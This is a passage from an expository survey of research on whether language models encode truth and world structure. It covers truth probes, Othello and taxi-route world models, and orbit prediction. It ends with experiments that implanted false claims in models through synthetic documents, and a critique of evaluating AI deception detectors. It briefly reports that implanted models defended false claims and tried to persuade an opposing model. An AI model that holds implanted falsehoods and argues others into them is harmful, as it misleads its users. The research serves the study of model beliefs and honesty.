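Farquhar and colleagues then tested what these methods find when the text contains another prominent feature. In their main example, the methods used the internal activity of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review prompt. CCS, PCA and a clustering method all classified the reviews well without the extra word, but with it their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. PCA and the clustering method now separated "Banana" from "Shed". The researchers trained CCS 50 times from different random starting points, and in a substantial number of runs its classifications matched the inserted word on every prompt.

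In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of classifying the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text, rather than any opinion.

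A further experiment makes this explanation less likely because its prompts only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. PCA and clustering still gave the right answers.

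Probes trained on labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answers. The methods without labels had picked out something else. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic would fix this. Tracking what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. If a ministry had its own consistent list of open bridges, a method that looked only for consistency could find that list.

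### Early probes trained on labels

Training a probe on labelled statements specifies which feature it should find, but someone must already know which statements are true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four standards for belief-like states, found that this probe failed on statements containing "not". A probe trained on "Paris is in France" may detect only that Paris and France are associated, which would not distinguish it from "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes picked up features unrelated to truth.

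Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered these doubts with cleaner data. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and models from the LLaMA-2 family with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their direction was the difference between two averages:

θ = average activations of true statements − average activations of false statements.

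For the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. The two kinds of statements seem to have little in common apart from being true or false.

The probes may have measured how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable. Negated statements help to rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated statements about cities. Probes trained to separate probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on sets like this, where true statements tended to be less probable, so a truth probe must detect something more than probability.

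Marks and Tegmark also intervened. They showed a model a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Then they added θ to the activations for false statements and recorded D again. They report the size of the effect as

(D for false statements after the change − D for false statements before it) / (D for true statements − D for false statements before the change).

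An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. For example, if D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is (0.42 + 0.6)/1.2 = 0.85. The measured effect was 0.85 for the 13-billion-weight model with a direction that came from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

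A direction derived from probable and improbable text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the same model, even though it classified truth poorly. The effect may be due to the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in these statements about Spanish words. A strong effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also say they could not distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

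### Negation, layers and wording

Later studies of newer models found that the result depends on where in the model researchers look. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested four Llama and Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. Most of their detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained a separate probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France".

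From the fourth layer on, these probes separated true from false almost perfectly in new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, where random guessing gives 0.5. They scored almost all false statements above true ones, as we would expect if they detected whether a city and a country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained in the same way worked on negated statements too. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported may therefore depend partly on which layer a probe uses.

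Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing old ones. Negation then did not hurt performance for the probe and model they examined most closely, and they attribute the earlier failures to the trained probe rather than to what the model encodes. This fits the results from different layers. The activations can contain the information needed to handle negation even if a direction learned from affirmative statements misses it.

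Other changes did make the probes worse at separating true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences in the style of the film character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion weights on four sets of statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell as the wording became less probable. The decline was similar for most models, but it was fastest for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B.

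The typos prove little by themselves, because people also find garbled sentences hard to judge. Translation is stronger evidence, because it reduced the separation considerably even though the translated sentences were not measurably less probable to the model. If an internal state represented the fact that Paris is in France, we might expect it to respond to the same claim in ordinary French.

The researchers also analyzed separately the questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. Separation between true and false statements was better for these questions, but it declined about as fast with unusual wording as for the full set. A model can therefore answer a benchmark question correctly while its internal distinction between truth and falsehood depends heavily on the claim's wording.

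### Unfamiliar and fictional statements

Most of these experiments use only true and false statements, but models also process text about places that do not exist. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of statement that they count as neither true nor false. Fictional statements, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, come from well-known stories. Unfamiliar statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", contain invented names that should not appear in any model's training data.

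For each of sixteen models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the other groups of statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed. As a control, they repeated this with random numbers in place of activations.

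| Subject | Unfamiliar statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random numbers relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Definitions of words | 40.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

(These percentages follow from the counts that Dies and colleagues give. In a few places, their printed percentages differ slightly.)

Dies and colleagues interpret the large changes as weaknesses in how models encode truth. But the models' activations stayed the same throughout, so what the models represented as true did not change. The test shows how hard it is for a linear probe to group unfamiliar statements with true ones without changing how it classifies other statements. That difficulty depends on how the activations are arranged. It is less clear that a model with a good representation of truth would have to pass the test,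 since calling a statement like "Dostab is a scencer" true would be an odd use of the word.

True and false statements about real cities were much closer to each other than either were to fictional statements. Averaged over the models, the distance between true and false statements was 0.40, while true statements were 0.58 from unfamiliar ones and 2.28 from fictional ones. A search for the most prominent difference in a mixture of these statements would probably first separate the statements about real cities from the fictional ones.

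The results may also apply to statements about the bridges that no report mentions. Like statements about Norminsk, these have the form of factual claims, but the model has stored nothing about their subjects. A truth direction learned from well-known statements could be least reliable for these statements, which are the ones a user would most want to check with it.

### Counting, arithmetic and impossible statements

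Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Some of their statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones. But a probe trained on lists of only two cities, which the model could check without counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes worked well on equations with one operation, but probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

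Adding instructions to the prompt also changed the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. It is therefore misleading to speak of a model's truth direction without giving the layer, task and prompt. Poulis and colleagues tested only fairly small models and probed only the last token of each prompt, so a larger model, or a probe that used more of the activations, might do better.

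These tests also mix two kinds of falsehood. "Chicago is in Canada" could have been true if the border had run elsewhere, but "37 + 15 = 53" could not have been true. Probes trained on one-step sums separated simple true statements about cities from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, so the model seems to encode both kinds of falsehood similarly at that layer.

This supports a general truth direction, but a single direction that puts both kinds on the same side does not encode the difference between them. Someone who understands bridges can tell that bridge 17 might have been closed today, but could not have been both open and closed to the same traffic at the same moment. To look for this difference in a model, researchers would need a probe with separate labels for true, false and impossible statements, matched for wording and familiarity. Contradictions are rare in ordinary text,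 so without this matching a probe could succeed by detecting unusual statements. Poulis and colleagues cite Ying and colleagues (2026), who found that probes have trouble generalising across empirical, logical and fictional truths.

For factuality benchmarks, the statements that matter most are those a model generates itself, but most of the statements above came from templates or existing datasets. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic test sets, including some from statements that the models had generated. With two openly available models, they confirmed part of the earlier findings but found that generalising to the generated statements remained difficult. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" may therefore reveal little about whether a chatbot's internal activity reflects its own mistakes.

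### How a truth direction could arise

It is not obvious why models trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that encodes the first claim as false can therefore better predict the next one.

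They tested the idea in a very small model with artificial text. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were the correct ones. Otherwise, both were random choices from a list of A attributes. A model that had memorised the correct attributes but ignored whether the first one was right would give the second correct attribute the probability

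ρ + (1 − ρ)/A.

With ρ = 0.5 and A = 512, this is about 0.501. A model that checked the first attribute could do much better, because a correct one makes the second almost certain to be correct, while a wrong one leaves it a random choice. For large A, the gain per example is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

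The model developed a truth direction even when 99% of the examples were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, but the direction appeared only after about 7,500. The fully trained version never developed one without false examples.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the model does this. It compares the attribute the text gives for a subject with the one it has stored. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel and the activations become smaller. A later step rescales all activations to a standard size. This turns the difference in size into a separation between true and false examples, and makes the model more confident in its stored attributes after a true example.

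The full-sized model Llama-3-8B behaved in a way that fits this account. It gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations made correct endings more probable, even after false sentences, which partly reversed such effects. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible origin of truth directions and don't expect large models to have exactly the same one.

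Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If these do too, a truthful article about a cancelled strike would contain a "false" event, and the figures would be little evidence about false statements.

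### Agreement with most of the text

In this artificial text, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth encoded by large models as consistency with most of their training data. Suppose twenty reports list bridge 17 as open and one correctly lists it as closed. A direction of this kind would mark "Bridge 17 is open" as true.

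The direction may be about the world even if it arose from agreement among statements. People also come to believe things because most of their sources agree, and their beliefs are still about the world. Knowing that a state arose this way lets us predict when it will be wrong about the bridges, but doesn't by itself settle whether the state represents the bridges or statements about them.

The finding weakens one argument that models represent the world, which is that a model could separate thousands of true statements from false ones only by representing what they are about. The small model did so by comparing each attribute with a stored one, and its training text described no world beyond the strings.

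Theories that base content on function give another reason to think that the direction in such cases represents text rather than the world. The direction in the small model survived training because it helped to predict the next attribute by indicating whether the example agreed with what the text usually says. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models can acquire functions concerned with the world, but they rely mainly on later training that rewards true answers, which the small model did not have. Applying their argument to a truth direction in a chatbot would require showing that this later training preserved or changed the direction because doing so helped the model answer truthfully.

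Agreement with most of the text must also mean more than that a model has seen a statement, or one like it, many times. Probably no one had published the lists of five cities that Poulis and colleagues used, yet a probe could separate true counts from false ones fairly well. The model must have combined what it had stored about each city. The direction would then register agreement with what the text implies, which is closer to representing the cities. But an error in the text about where Dortmund is could still lead to a wrong count.

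Long calculations would provide stronger evidence, because their answers do not depend on what most people have written, but the probes did worst on equations with several operations. For facts about bridges or cities, researchers need cases where most of the text is wrong, and one way to get them is to implant false facts in a model.

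## Looking for the structure of the world in a model's internal activity

Someone who knows a region well has something like a map of it, not just a list of true sentences, and can use the map to answer questions she has never been asked. Some researchers therefore look inside models for the structure of a whole domain instead of a truth direction. They began with a board game, because a program can compute exactly what the board should look like after any series of moves.

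### A board that the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know each disc's current colour, which can change many times during a game.

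In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The model never received the rules, a board or any information about which squares are neighbours. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

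The model had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it could not have seen was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% for an untrained network. A small neural network probe misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. If that probe had been computing the board itself, it should also have done well on the untrained network, whose activations still contain some information about the moves.

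In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75%. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researchers described the structure in different terms from those the model uses.

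### Changing the board

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues stopped it partway through a game and altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, whereas its original predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

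Some of the altered boards could never occur in a legal game, and the model made even fewer errors on these (0.06, compared with 2.59 without the change). The model therefore cannot have been matching the altered activations to a list of legal moves it had seen. It seems to work out legal moves from whatever board its activations encode.

But the encoded board doesn't explain all of the model's moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left, because a larger share of them are then legal moves. Changing the encoded board still changed the moves late in the game, so the model apparently used both methods. Even a model that represents a domain may therefore get some of its answers without using that representation.

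These experiments are several years old and used one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, which uses no labelled examples. The models also learned very similar features for the board, so the result doesn't depend on one network's design.

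### Why a move list is a special case

A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas reports about bridges leave most things out and are sometimes wrong. A move in one of the random games cannot be wrong, because nobody played those games on a real board, and the entry "C5" is the move itself rather than a report of it. The board in the game is therefore the same as the board the text implies, so we cannot ask which of them the model represents.

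In a real game, the board and the written record of moves could differ. Suppose a player puts a disc on D6 and the scorer writes D3. The model receives only the record, so it would presumably encode the board that follows from D3. We could then say that the model was wrong about the board on the table or that it was right about the board in the record. We face the same choice when a model repeats a mistaken report about a bridge.

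The Othello experiments are good evidence that a model trained only to predict tokens can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. They do not test whether a model's internal structure matches the world when the text is wrong.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for structure in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same with the years in which historical figures died and the dates of songs, films, books and news headlines. They measured success on names that the probe had not trained on with

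R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances from the average).

A probe that always predicted the average position would score about 0, and a perfect one would score 1. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. The scores for the dates ranged from 0.75 for headlines to 0.89 for songs, films and books. The New York places included obscure ones such as the Borden Avenue Bridge, which may explain the low score.

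Gurnee and Tegmark considered an objection to their own result. Suppose the model encodes only which country each place is in. A probe could then multiply the feature for each country by that country's latitude and add up the results:

predicted latitude = (in France) × 46 + (in Japan) × 36 + …

Each bracket is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. This would put every French town in the middle of France. The model would contain no map, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates it was trained on.

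To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the positions of places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the figure was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not. The probes put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also have features for regions that cross borders. The evidence is weaker still for New York, where leaving out a borough raised the figure from 26% to 43%, close to chance.

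In another test, they left out a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, instead of a country. For places around the world, the figure rose only from 11% to 15%, so the model seems to encode the positions of cities and lakes in much the same way.

A different objection is that the text already contains a rough map, because people tend to mention nearby places together. Researchers used such patterns to estimate the positions of cities well before large language models existed. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh did the same for the fictional Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. A map in a model's activations might therefore reflect how people write about places rather than the places themselves.

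Leaving out countries does not address this objection, because the patterns in text would also put an unfamiliar French town near Belgium. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but a much larger model trained on far more text could have extracted more from the same patterns. Williams's proposed test for capitals could help if applied to places that are close together but rarely mentioned together, such as towns on either side of a closed border.

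The evidence that models use these coordinates is also limited. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest model whose activation rose and fell with release dates. They gave the model unfinished sentences about a song, a film and a book, each ending "was written in 19", and fixed the unit at different values. This changed the most probable decade in all three cases. The model therefore uses the unit to write dates, but might not use it for anything else. The experiment by Chen and colleagues that disturbed the encoded positions of cities comes closer to testing whether a model uses a map.

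*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data on dates and American places but looks for curves and surfaces in the activations as well as straight directions. It describes the shape of the encoding in more detail than earlier probes did, but it studies only the smallest Llama 2 model, released in 2023.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model's answers about Manhattan fitted together as the parts of a map do. They used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections to generate routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly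 changed the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

All three models seemed to have learned the city's street layout. Nearly 100% of their next turns followed a real street. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, even for journeys they had not trained on, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. That model would score almost full marks on a factuality benchmark made up of such journeys.

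But a test of single steps can be too easy. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A move is legal if the column isn't full. A program with no information about the board that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions.

They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes to the hospital both reach the north end of bridge 17, a driver has the same options from there whichever route she took. **Compression precision** is the share of such cases in which the model allows the same continuations after both routes. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

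A model should also treat different positions differently. For a pair of positions A and B, the researchers listed the shortest continuations that are possible from A but not from B, and calculated

distinction recall = continuations on the list that the model allows from A but not from B / all continuations on the list.

They also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue. A valid route to the destination always remained.

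Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of the Othello models from Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and one on championship games. The table combines results from both studies. "Position read by probe" means the current intersection for taxis and the state of each square for Othello.

| Training data | Legal next moves | Position read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
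|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxis, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxis, random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

A probe could usually read the right intersection from the models trained on shortest routes, but those models often treated two routes to the same place differently. Detours also made them produce invalid routes. Replacing only 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from one of these models from 99% to 69%.

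Compression precision is a strict measure, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is a mismatch. If mismatches were independent and equally likely in every continuation, a score of 0.50 would mean only about 2.3% of continuations were mismatches, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. The model trained on random walks may therefore have a better map than you would guess from its score.

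Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that this model's routes implied, adding a street whenever a route used one that does not exist. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips. But the model still found a valid route 97% of the time when detours replaced half of its turns, which shows that an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile.

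The models that did well had trained on random moves. People and route planners avoid bad moves, so their records leave out most of the unusual positions that detours lead to. The models trained on random moves also had more data. For Othello, they had 20 million games, compared with about 112,000 championship games. For the taxi models, though, the amount of data probably doesn't explain everything, because the model trained with altered street lengths had about 14 times as much text as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better with detours. Ordinary writing seems more like the championship games, since people mostly write about what is usual or interesting.

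Vafa and colleagues adapted the tests for eight large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution. But its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after another set that left the same arrangements possible. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better on a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. The same test with more people and seats would show whether they had overcome the problem or still failed on larger puzzles.

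### Decoding, intervention and coherence

Suppose a model has learned a separate rough map of the streets for each of its usual routes, and bridge 17 appears in several of them. A probe might read the model's position from whichever map is in use, and an intervention that changes the position in that map might change the next turn.

The sketches could still disagree. One might allow a left turn after bridge 17 while another did not, and testers would notice only if they compared routes that reach the bridge from different directions. Coherence tests make this comparison, so they can help show that a model has one representation of the bridge rather than several unconnected ones. But they examine only the model's outputs, so they would miss a coherent map that the model contained but used unreliably.

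The Othello model trained on random games did well on all three kinds of test. It is probably the clearest case of a language model representing a domain, but it is also the case where the text and the domain are the same thing.

### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can also test whether a model can use what it has learned for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by examining a model's inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from a little data. Someone who understood an Othello board could learn from a few examples to report which player had more discs. If training has taught a model to represent the board, the model should also learn such tasks easily.

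They applied this to planets. Their model trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The simulation used Newton's laws, on which the force between a sun and a planet is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to predict this force. On our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

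Vafa and colleagues also trained their model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they ran the same search on another model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that their model had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb instead of a single law.

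The path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does. The positions may therefore not have contained enough information to calculate the force, unless the data also showed the sun's slight wobble. This would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. The program may also have been fitting formulas to noise, in which case the model had not learned any law of gravity.

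Either way, the result doesn't show that the model failed to represent the planets' orbits. Johannes Kepler described those orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. A model that had learned something like Kepler's ellipses could represent where planets go without representing forces.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar limit in Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model of the type used in chatbots scored 0.703 after earlier training on Othello games and 0.708 without that training. Four other types of network improved with training on the games, but none scored above 0.69.

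When they trained models to predict the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to continue the list of moves. Both this result and the nearly complete boards that Nanda and colleagues decoded can be right, though they are hard to reconcile. Activations may contain a whole board even if further training on a new task does not readily use it.

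A network's design also affects which structure it learns. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to such built-in assumptions to explain why forces did not emerge in Vafa and colleagues' model.

A model may not need the equivalent of Newton's law to be factual. It could represent which bridges are open without representing why bridges close, and still do well on most questions about them, though it would not do well on questions about the unreported bridge over the flooded river.

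## Experiments that separate the statements from the world

Most experiments on truth directions and internal maps covered subjects on which the training text was right. On those subjects, an internal state that follows the facts gives the same readings as one that follows the text. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where the text is wrong, the facts change while the model is working, or no text gives the answer.

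### Bridges that the reports get wrong

A claim can be true or false, and the available text can state or deny it, which makes four kinds of case. The table sorts the hundred bridges into these four kinds for the claim that a bridge is open.

| Bridge | Number | Reading if the state follows the facts | Reading if the state follows the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, reported as open | 45 | Open | Open |
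| Closed, reported as closed | 45 | Closed | Closed |
| Open, reported as closed | 5 | Open | Closed |
| Closed, reported as open | 5 | Closed | Open |

Only the ten misreported bridges can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, a reading differs from what the state follows 10% of the time. A reading that matches the report for a misreported bridge is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the state follows the reports as if it follows the facts. Three independent readings like this multiply the odds that the state follows the reports rather than the facts by 9³ = 729.

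A state that tracks what a typical writer would say, or what raters would approve of, will usually give the same readings as one that tracks the reports. An exception would be a state that tracks the approval of raters who had visited the bridges themselves.

Even a clear result would not settle whether the state is about the report or the bridge. If the reading matches a false report, the model could be representing the report correctly or the bridge incorrectly. The misreported bridges can provide evidence that the state is about the bridge only if something besides the false report could lead the model to the right answer, such as other text that implies the bridge is closed, or a sensor on the bridge.

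### Implanting false claims

Researchers can create misreported facts by changing the text and leaving the world alone. *Believe it or not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, sorted into four classes by how plausible they would be to a model.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
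| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, one claim at a time. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. The web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

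They compared this with two methods that need less compute. One puts the claim in the model's system prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. The other edits the model's weights directly to replace one association with another.

A model might repeat a claim without treating it as true, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. They first tested whether the claim affected the model's answers in other tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim better than the true one. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually used the false claim, though less often when it was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed to produce this effect.

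The researchers tested whether prompted and trained models would keep a claim when it was challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent, but they held egregious claims much less firmly.

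In a test of six claims on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning (up to about 1,200 tokens) did not consistently reduce belief in the claims. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on the models' internal activations, using 200 general-knowledge questions, and applied it to the implanted claims. In models trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the true claim it had replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. The results were much the same for prompted models, which often dropped their claims when challenged, so passing this probe is not enough to show a firm belief.

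A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. The researchers added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

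The model may not have disbelieved the falsehoods that the probe detected. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text is.

When the text changed and the facts did not, the model's internal marking of truth mostly changed with the text. This does not show that the marking represents text rather than the world, since a person who had read 40,000 convincing forgeries about concrete would probably also come to believe something false about it.

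The effect on other tasks is more informative, because storing only a sentence about cakes would not explain why a model changed a maintenance budget. But the 40,000 documents may already have spelled out many such consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason why training on them worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

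*Believe it or not* uses tests of belief that researchers could apply to any model, altered or not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that implanting a claim therefore doesn't solve the problem of telling what a model believes. The model might be role-playing someone who lives in the world the documents describe, and researchers would need the same kinds of evidence as before to rule this out. Implanting gives them control over the text and a known false answer, but no independent check on belief.

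### Why the gravity claim stayed brittle

The results for the egregious claims suggest that something in a model can resist false text. One explanation is that the model represents how gravity, orbits and tides fit together, and an inverse cube law does not fit. Another is that 40,000 documents are few compared with all the text that states or uses the inverse square law.

The gravity model's behaviour seems to favour the second explanation. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. If the model relied on a single representation of the world in which the law was false, we would expect that to affect its answers to the physics problems too. Perhaps it drew on the new documents when solving problems and on older text about scientific errors when asked for criticism. This evidence is not decisive,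 though, because people can also fail to apply what they know.

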